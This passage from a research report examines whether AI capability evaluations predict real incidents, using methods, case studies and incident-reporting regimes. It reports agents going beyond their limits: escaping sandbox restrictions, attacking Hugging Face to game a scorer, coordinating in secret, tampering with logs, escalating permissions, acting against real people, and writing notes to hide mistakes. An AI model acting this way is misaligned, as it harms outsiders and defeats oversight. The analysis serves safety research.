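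Comparison events, which go through the same reporting channel but should not depend on capability, can partly correct for changes in use and attention. Billing errors are one example. Suppose that after a model change, reports of an agent deleting files rise from 10 to 30, while reports of billing errors rise from 20 to 40. Changes in use and attention have apparently doubled the number of reports, so we would expect 20 deletion reports even if the agent were no more likely to delete files. The 30 reports are 1.5 times that number. The correction fails if the model change makes people especially likely to report deletions.

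*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) comes closest to testing whether capability scores track incident rates. It examines an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers rated 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026 for problems such as delays and poor structure. Two reviewers rated the same batches so differently that when the stricter one joined, a real improvement looked like a plateau. After the researchers corrected for this difference, the quality score rose by 0.53 standard deviations.

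Zhang and Esposito then compared the scores with support tickets. From May to mid-September, interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues on the same dashboard. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. Scores and tickets both suggested improvement, which is encouraging, but two series that each change steadily will usually appear to agree. Their model includes users' tendency to complain, and they accept that a shift in that tendency could produce the same pattern. They draw a conclusion only about the direction of the change.

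Their before-and-after comparisons show why one overall score isn't enough. After a large update in April, the quality score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures also rose, by 4.7 percentage points, though a fault in the recording system may explain some of those failures. As a check, the researchers tested a date in April when the model's supplier launched a new version that the firm did not adopt, and the quality score barely moved. But the largest jump in quality came in late May, seven weeks after the last logged update. A researcher who compared only the periods before and after known updates could have credited a model with a change that had some other cause.

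The study covers one agent and scores real interviews instead of capability tests, so it does not show whether a model's test score predicts its incident rate. Its methods would suit a study of that question, but Zhang and Esposito had daily ticket counts and an estimate of the number of interviews, which public incident databases don't provide.

Random assignment would make the test stronger still. A company could give half of its users the old model and half the new one without telling them which they had. Permissions, tasks, skill and reporting would then be about equal in both groups. If the two models caused 2 and 4 incidents per million runs, observing 68 incidents would take about 23 million runs. GitHub's coding assistant reportedly had 13 million sessions in June 2026, so if a session is roughly one run, a test on a product of that size could be finished in about two months.

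## What a single incident can show about an evaluation

Measuring how incident rates change with capability scores takes dozens of incidents, but a single one can sometimes show that an evaluation was wrong. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, an evaluator who had concluded that it couldn't do this under similar conditions was mistaken. The effect on other conclusions is weaker:

| Conclusion from the evaluation | What one well-documented incident adds |
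|---|---|
| The agent can't do this | Refutes it, if the conditions were similar |
| The agent can do this | Confirms it |
| The agent failed every time we tried | Nothing directly, since those attempts still failed |
| The agent rarely does this | Very little without the number of runs |

An agent that fails every attempt in an evaluation may still be able to do the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the security-testing company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol nine challenges from its hardest group, and the model solved none. If the true success rate were 28%, the model would still fail all nine about 5% of the time. Even a very low success rate matters when enough agents try. An attack that works 1% of the time will probably fail in all of 10 attempts, but it is almost certain to work at least once in 700 independent attempts.

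The absence of incidents doesn't refute an evaluation's finding that a model can carry out an attack, because a capable model may never have been in a situation that led it to attack, and an attack can stay secret for months. The Associated Press reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during security tests in May 2026, and that Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a newspaper inquiry. In August, it would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of a recorded case that Gemini couldn't do this.

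### Recording a hit, a miss or no prediction

A researcher can check an evaluation against one incident in four steps:

1. Write down what the evaluation implied before the event: which system, what act and under what conditions. The source should predate the event.
2. Establish what the agent did and which model it ran on, from logs or an investigation if possible.
3. Compare the conditions, including the safeguards, the target, the instructions and the number of agents.
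4. Record a *hit* if the evaluation implied that the agent could do what it did, and a *miss* if it implied that the agent couldn't do so under similar conditions. Record *no prediction* if it didn't cover the act or the conditions were too different.

The share of hits is not an accuracy rate, because the procedure starts only after an incident. An evaluator who declared every model capable of every attack would never record a miss, and the procedure would not reveal the false alarms.

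### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented, which makes it a good case for trying the procedure.

OpenAI's 9 July system card rates Sol's cybersecurity capability as High, one level below Critical. A model can reach Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened (well-defended) targets, given only a broad goal. In OpenAI's tests of widely used software, Sol found flaws and built parts of attacks but never a complete one. The card describes Sol and a cheaper model, Terra, as "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing.

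OpenAI used the same wording in a preview of the card, so it wrote this before the intrusion. The date is worth checking because the online card now includes a passage from 3 August. OpenAI also hedged its conclusion. In the card, it treats test results as a lower bound on what the models can do, and in its June announcement it warned that thresholds can't capture every way of using a model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the event. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some that were stuck found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had permitted neither. From 10 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and some private data.

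The public account changed over the following weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and described it as an attempt to get test solutions. By late August, OpenAI had found that the unreleased model was mainly responsible, although agents running on Sol had reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data to a public page.

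The motive also turned out to be different. Cotra, who took part in an outside investigation by METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents had already found a way to work out the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. A researcher who coded the incident on 22 July would have got the motive wrong and might have matched the whole event to Sol's scores.

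The conditions also differed from those of the earlier tests. Hundreds of agents shared their discoveries on an improvised message board and built on each other's work across separate runs. They targeted Hugging Face's live systems, whereas OpenAI had tested Sol on browsers and other hardened software. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't specify how well defended a target must be to count as hardened, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face's systems qualify.

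The table applies the fourth step to several earlier findings about Sol. The first three come from OpenAI's card, and the last from METR's evaluation in June.

| Finding before the intrusion | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sol didn't complete attacks on hardened targets | Agents completed an attack, but mostly on another model | No prediction |
| Irregular: Sol found unknown flaws in widely used systems | Agents found and used unknown flaws | Hit |
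| AISI: Sol can attack small, weakly defended networks if it starts inside them and has instructions to attack | Agents got in from outside, without such instructions | No prediction |
| METR: Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold | Agents attacked a company in order to cheat | Hit for cheating; no prediction of how far they would go |

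Irregular gets a hit for a finding about Sol, but OpenAI does not get a miss, because an ability in one model is a good reason to expect it in a more capable model from the same company, while a missing ability is no reason to expect the more capable model to lack it too. OpenAI's card covered only the GPT-5.6 family, and anyone who took it as a guide to what all of the company's models could do that month would have been badly wrong.

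OpenAI didn't change Sol's rating afterwards, and its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* still rates a new release of the model High. Keeping the rating is defensible if the other model did most of the work, but it doesn't show that the original rating was right.

### Expected ability, unexpected behaviour

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which appeared the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, argues that people should have expected the ability behind the attack. Several independent tests had shown that leading models could find flaws in real software and use them to break into realistic systems. AISI had found that Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could take over a simulated company network, which would take human experts several working days. On Epoch AI's own index of cybersecurity tests, Sol and Mythos scored far above the earlier trend.

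Epoch AI makes this argument only about the models' ability. It treats their choice to attack as a separate matter and accepts that the exact details would have been hard to predict. Within those limits, the argument is fairly convincing, because evaluators had already measured models' skill at finding unknown flaws and moving through a network.

Still, the relevant test results are much easier to pick out once the outcome is known. OpenAI's card reports that Sol solved 19 of Irregular's 197 challenges based on current software and devices. Irregular judged the model about as strong as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, and still limited against hardened targets. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also points out that each success compromised a system in common use. The 19 successes looked like a warning after the intrusion, but if July had passed without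 an attack, somebody could have cited the 178 failures to explain why.

Writing predictions when a model comes out, before anything has gone wrong, is the best protection against hindsight. For older incidents, a researcher could give the evaluation documents to people who don't know the outcome, along with a list of real and invented events, and ask which ones the model could have caused. That might work for an obscure incident, but the Hugging Face incident is already too well known.

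Epoch AI was also explaining a simpler event than the one that took place. Cotra already knew about the attack when she joined the investigation, but she was wrong about its scale, the amount of messaging and the agents' goals. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together against Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and some tried to tamper with the records of their actions. These surprises mostly concern what the agents were inclined to do together, which the benchmark scores in Epoch AI's argument don't measure.

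An even clearer example came a few days later, between 25 and 28 July, when agents in AISI's tests took unsanctioned action against real people. By then the Hugging Face intrusion was public, and AISI had itself measured Sol's hacking skills. Yet AISI wrote that its agents acted "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

AISI had published no forecast to check against the incident, but researchers can infer what it expected from its test set-up. It left the agents' internet connection open because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It also didn't specifically tell the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. The faulty prompts in some runs don't fully explain the behaviour, because other agents misbehaved even with the instructions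 they needed.

A single incident is much better evidence of capability than of propensity. It proves that an agent can do something, but not how often it would do so or whether it would under other conditions. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. The model could presumably still carry out the attack, but it tries far less often.

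During the intrusion, some agents read the message board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical and declined to join. Comparing the 700 attackers with the 1,200 agents that communicated doesn't give a general rate of misbehaviour, because it leaves out agents that never found a way to communicate.

What an agent believed also matters for propensity. An agent that attacks a real company while believing the company is simulated has shown the same ability as one that knows the truth, but not the same willingness to do harm. AISI couldn't be certain when its agent understood that its actions were real. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic reported in October that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun, even after the company told the model it was dealing with real people. In the Hugging Face incident, at least one agent noted in its reasoning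 that the company was a third party and that the attack was arguably unauthorised.

The intrusion is relevant to the running example. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. The agents met an obstacle, got past deliberate restrictions and harmed an outsider. This shows that skill at overcoming obstacles can contribute to an incident, but not that models with higher obstacle scores cause more incidents. METR's measure of cheating may have been the more relevant warning.

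### When the incident happens during a test

Outcome data used to check an evaluation should come from outside the test, but many of the best-documented agent incidents happened during tests, including 18 of the 44 cases on METR's list. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that, based on public accounts, none of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI occurred in ordinary commercial use. Evaluators had chosen the task and reduced the safeguards.

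Capability evaluations and incidents can overlap closely. Epoch AI cites ExploitGym as one of the benchmarks that gave reason to expect the attack, and the agents were taking that same test. Irregular provided some of the evidence about Sol's abilities and also ran the tests in which models from Google, Meta and Anthropic got into real companies' systems.

Incidents at different developers may not be independent. A spokesperson for Irregular said that Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If one faulty set-up exposed both companies' models to the internet, the two cases provide less evidence than two separate failures would.

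The best reply is that the consequences were real and people outside the test observed them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and found unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials, so its evidence didn't depend on how OpenAI graded the test. The break-in also didn't improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's grader didn't run the check they were trying to defeat.

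This reply is strong enough for claims about ability, because Hugging Face's live systems were not part of the exercise and breaking into them was a real outcome, even though a test led to it. It is much weaker for claims about ordinary use, because the evaluators still set the conditions. They removed the agent's safeguards, gave it an impossible hacking task and ran it alongside hundreds of others, which a customer who wants a spreadsheet tidied would not do. A test incident can therefore refute the claim that a model can't break into a live system, but not the claim that it rarely does so for customers.

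### Finding what a benchmark leaves out

Incidents can also show which kinds of failure a benchmark doesn't test. Kumar and colleagues compared the records in AIR with InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in the output of their tools. InjecAgent combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. Kumar and colleagues sorted these cases by "surface", the kind of system involved, and found that they covered only three of AIR's 12 surfaces: office assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186).

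All 1,054 InjecAgent cases involve an attacker, but 92 of AIR's records had none, and 87 of those involved actual harm. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on InjecAgent and still delete a customer's database because it misunderstood an ordinary request.

InjecAgent's cases all run in one general test framework, so taken literally it has only one surface. Kumar and colleagues counted three by matching each simulated tool to the kind of product it resembles. The 92 records also include robots, vehicles and cases in which an agent didn't act. The 38 in which a generative system acted are the fairer comparison for a benchmark of language-model agents.

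Under the four-step procedure, those 38 records are "no prediction" for InjecAgent because it does not test failures that occur without an attacker. A good score on it is therefore not evidence of general safety. To test for such failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying conditions such as the workload and the agent's permissions without adding an attacker's instructions. The obstacle test already does some of this.

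Jiao and colleagues use their study of child-related incidents to make a broader argument about what benchmarks miss. The team assigned one main cause to each of 1,331 incidents, most of which two members coded independently. They attributed 779 incidents (59%) to how organisations deployed and governed the systems, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model's behaviour or technical failures, and 59 (4%) to the handling of private data. In one case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a technical failure but point out that the error became serious because nobody had to confirm the alert before police responded.

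These results give limited support to the idea that testing a model alone will miss many causes of harm. Agreement on the main cause was only moderate, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Jiao and colleagues treat those findings as provisional. The study also allows only one cause per incident, which hides cases where a model's error and a poor deployment both contributed. We can learn little about agents from the study, because its detailed examples involve an image generator, a companion chatbot and the weapons detector.

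Despite its title, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* ran no benchmarks and didn't compare the incidents with the systems' earlier test results, so it can't show that systems which caused harm had passed their safety tests. Showing that would require finding each system's scores from before its incident, which is the first step of the procedure.

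## Other sources of outcome data for agents

A study of agents needs a defined event, a known probability that the event is reported, an identified system and a measure of exposure. Public incident databases are weak on the last three. Other sources could fill some of these gaps. Laws now require some companies to report incidents, developers keep logs of what their models do, and researchers can run trials in which they record every outcome. Road safety, software security and aviation faced the same problem earlier, and their experience shows which gaps matter most.

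### Reports that the law requires

Mengesha and colleagues describe four legal duties to report AI incidents, two in the European Union's AI Act and two in American state laws.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No duty to publish |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
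| **California, SB 53** | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| **New York, RAISE Act (from 2027)** | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | A state office | No duty to publish the reports |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Article 73 was due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. With such a delay, few incidents would be reported under Article 73 before those dates. California's first summary is not due until 2027, and it will be anonymous and aggregated, so nobody will be able to match its incidents to models.

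Most incidents in this study would fall outside these laws. The AI Act's high-risk category covers listed uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and general coding agents are not among them. California's law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Replit would probably have had no duty under any of the four laws to report that its agent had deleted a live database.

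The reports would also not show how much the systems were used, which is needed to calculate incident rates. Article 72 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, which might supply this figure. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the article specifies no method of analysis, so two companies' figures might not be comparable.

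Other countries add little outcome data. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also lists reporting mandates in China and South Korea, but Mengesha and colleagues found none outside the EU and the two states. The papers may define "incident" differently, since the Chinese rule requires companies to report "illegal content".

### The American definition of a control incident

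On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. The agencies were NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks. The guidance calls advanced agents "super intelligence" (SI) agents, but its definition is close to the ordinary definition of an agent.

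An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The incident can happen in development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

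This definition suits the running example better than the databases' definitions do, because it covers an agent that gets around a deliberate restriction even if nothing breaks. Codex raising its own permissions in read-only mode would probably qualify. The definition would exclude the Grok trading bot that obeyed an instruction in Morse code, because an attacker supplied the instruction.

Unintentional mistakes are harder to classify. When Antigravity erased the D: drive, it arguably broke an implicit limit on its task, so someone classifying incidents could count the mistake as a control incident. The guidance also sets no threshold for "significant", and the agencies leave a common severity score to future work. Two companies could therefore both follow the guidance and count quite different events.

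National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to meet their legal duties first, then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA. It also advises them to notify affected parties, and to inform the public when and where rules require it. Because companies can choose not to share anything beyond their legal duties, this guidance does not make the reporting probability known either.

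The current count of agent incidents is uncertain. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga puts the number of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from July to October 2026 at about 30, but his own tally of lab reports and documented instances is more than 80. Although he has a commercial interest in the subject, a gap this large is unsurprising when there is no agreed unit of counting.

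A common format would help with that. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, another opinion piece, proposes a short record of the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, the evidence, how people detected and contained it, the effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. This would be enough to code most incidents, but it omits the model's version, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan want in every report, and the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong.

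NIST may still fill some of these gaps. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas for future work.

### Developers' own logs

Developers' logs contain much of the information that the databases lack. They can show which model, version and tools were used, and they include the runs that went well. Developers can also use them to find incidents that the victims missed. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. Those break-ins might never have reached a database if Anthropic had not searched its own records.

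The logs also allow a better choice of denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan in the company's search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. An agent can't break into a real company without a connection, so the flagged transcripts are a closer measure of the opportunities for harm than the full 481 million.

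| Denominator | Transcripts | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything searched** | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| **Signs of internet access** | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |

The second rate is 52 times the first. It probably still understates the rate per opportunity, because a web address can appear in a transcript without a live connection, and many of these agents had no instruction to attack anything.

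Agents write summaries of their work so that they can continue a long task. OpenAI has released the share of monitored summaries in which a model included instructions to itself to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. According to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, the share was 2.15% in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% in the training of GPT-6 Astra.

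These figures are closer to the comparison a validation study needs than anything in the public databases, because they cover one kind of event in two named models, with a denominator for each. They also fit the idea that more capable models can behave better. But comparing two models can't separate the effect of capability from that of everything else that changed between them, including the training. The event is also a note made during training, which may never lead to harm, so the figures are better evidence about propensity than about outcomes.

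The main weakness of developers' logs is that the developer decides what to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI will prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These priorities are sensible for warning other developers but bad for collecting outcome data. OpenAI might report the first time an agent deletes a customer's files in some unusual way but not the next 500 such deletions, so published cases could become rarer as the failure became more common.

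According to Mediafax, OpenAI accepts that its case reports don't measure frequency. The company plans to develop more objective criteria with outsiders. An analyst quoted in NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) calls the process a step in the right direction, but still "internal and voluntary".

A more useful release would be a quarterly count, for every model, of total runs and of runs in which the agent took one of a few predefined actions, such as deleting files outside its task. An outside auditor could check a random sample. Unlike the transcript study of posts on X, these counts would not be limited by dependence on users' screenshots, and they would not expose any customer's work. Outside checks can also improve the count. Anthropic, for example, found the transcripts behind its fourth incident while preparing material for METR.

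### Field trials

Researchers can avoid unknown reporting rates by giving agents real work and recording every outcome, including the successes. They then also know which model they used and how many times they ran it. In three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems after release, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known step in this direction. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus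 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index measures capability much better than harm. The agent gets a brief and some files and hands in a product, so it can't, for example, delete a client's live database. If its work is bad, the judges reject it and nobody is harmed. The judges also grade only the finished product, not the steps the agent took, so a safe failure and a reckless one count the same.

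A harm trial would need different tasks and many more of them. The index has 240 projects. Even if an agent did no damage in 240 runs, its true rate of harmful runs could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% range), which would be alarming in a product with millions of users. Comparing two models takes even more runs, because detecting a twofold difference requires about 68 incidents, as calculated earlier. If one model causes harm in 1 run per 1,000 and the other in 2, collecting 68 incidents takes about 45,000 runs. Events ten times as common would require only about 4,500, so a trial should count small failures, such as an overwritten file, as well as disasters.

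For the running example, researchers could give each model the same office tasks and plant obstacles in some of them. Some obstacles would be technical faults, and others would be restrictions somebody had set on purpose. After each run, software could compare the files and permissions with a list of what should have changed. This would catch even an agent that finished the task by unlocking a folder without reporting it.

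It is hard to decide how realistic a trial should be. If agents work in a copy of a company's systems, any damage is simulated and the trial becomes another evaluation. Harm in the live systems would be real, but a responsible firm would add backups, limit the agents' permissions and have a person watch them, all of which make harm less likely than in ordinary use. A reasonable compromise might be to let firms use agents as they normally would, assign the models at random, and have somebody inspect a sample of runs whether or not anyone complained.

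### What made crash and software data usable

Self-driving cars have the best outcome data of any AI system in wide use. The crash rates given earlier combine crash reports with miles driven. A crash is easier to define than an agent's mistake, and it usually leaves physical damage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) orders companies to report crashes that meet set criteria, so companies can't choose which of those crashes to report.

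NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so researchers depend on what companies publish or tell other regulators. Two companies can also report the same crash. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order so that companies generally no longer had to report minor crashes with less than about $1,000 in property damage. That change could account for some of the fall in the crash rate between 2024 and 2025.

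Software security offers a closer parallel to checking a capability score, because researchers in that field have compared a score with later events. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Many firms repair the highest-scoring flaws first, as if the score predicted which flaws attackers will use, though it was never designed to do that. *The EPSS Model*, published by the association of security teams that maintains CVSS (FIRST), compares the scores of 139,473 published flaws with attacks recorded during October 2023.

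| CVSS score | Flaws | Attacks recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 or higher** | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% |
| **Below 7** | 59,449 | 686 | 1.2% |

High-scoring flaws were more than three times as likely to be attacked, so the score had some predictive value. But if a firm had repaired all of them, 96% of its repairs would have been to flaws with no recorded attack that month. FIRST also tested its Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses past attacks and other data to estimate the chance that a flaw will be attacked in the next 30 days. EPSS gave 3,735 flaws at least a 10% chance. Of these, 65% were attacked, but they made up only 63% of all attacked flaws.

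This test was possible because each flaw has a public identification number, which lets a researcher match a score to an attack without guessing, and because the catalogue also lists the flaws that nobody attacked. Incident databases have no equivalent of that list. Since the unit of analysis is the flaw, the test doesn't require a count of how many computers run the software, although widely used software probably attracts more attacks.

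These outcome records are also imperfect. Security sensors mostly recognise attacks that someone has written a detection rule for. If security firms write rules for severe flaws first, recorded attacks will rise with the score even if real attacks don't, just as publicity could inflate the number of recorded incidents for high-scoring agents. Kumar and colleagues also cite audits which found that inconsistencies in the American vulnerability catalogue had changed the conclusions of later research.

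A model like EPSS would be useful for agents because it could combine capability scores with permissions, task types and past failures. But EPSS was trained on thousands of exploited vulnerabilities, and the public record of harmful agent incidents is far smaller.

### Why NASA's aviation reports don't give rates

Aviation shows that good exposure data aren't enough to estimate incident rates. Airlines and regulators know how many flights take off, and pilots and other staff can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Yet Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA, these reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. Reporting is voluntary, so nobody knows what share of events is reported or whether that share is stable. If reports of runway errors doubled, the cause could be more errors or a greater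 willingness to report them.

The same features make the system good at gathering candid reports. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to an agency that isn't a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration handed the system to NASA because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability, so pilots who trust those promises will describe near misses that accident records would not contain.

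Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identified seven choices in the design of a system:

- whether its goal is learning or accountability
- who sends and who receives reports
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who can learn the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

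They found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals require conflicting design choices. People are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Regulators may not want many reports either, if a high number would make them look bad.

A third goal is to check capability scores. For this, reporting should be mandatory for a few easily defined events, such as an agent deleting live data without permission, so that the probability of reporting is high and similar for every developer. The recipient should publish the number of events and runs for each model. Reports should name the model, but the person reporting can stay anonymous. Near misses and awkward details belong in a separate voluntary system like NASA's, and researchers should not use those reports to calculate rates.

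It may be best for incident reports to go to others as well as developers. Wei and Heim point to pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres each hold part of the evidence and report through different channels. Evidence about agent incidents is similarly scattered. When a firm loses files in an agent incident, the firm knows what happened, the product's maker knows what permissions the agent had, and the model's developer may have the logs. Wei and Heim also found that some developers had no channel for users to report harm.

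The table compares these sources on the four requirements.

| Source | Defined event | Reporting probability | Identified system | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory AI reports** | Yes, but only severe harm | Unknown so far; probably higher than for press reports | Known to authorities, not to the public | Not public |
| **Voluntary control-incident reports** | Partly; "significant" has no threshold | Unknown | Depends on the company | No |
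| **Developers' logs** | Yes, if the developer fixes one in advance | High for logged, easily detected events; unknown for published cases | Yes | Yes, but rarely published |
| **Field trials** | Yes | Close to 1 if researchers check every run | Yes | Yes |
| **US self-driving crash reports** | Yes, though the criteria changed in 2025 | High, because reporting is mandatory | Yes | Miles, from other sources |
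| **Software flaws and attacks** | Yes | Unknown; depends on sensors | Yes, by public number | All published flaws, not computers at risk |
| **NASA's aviation reports** | Broad | Unknown and possibly changing | Mostly removed to protect reporters | Flights, from other sources |
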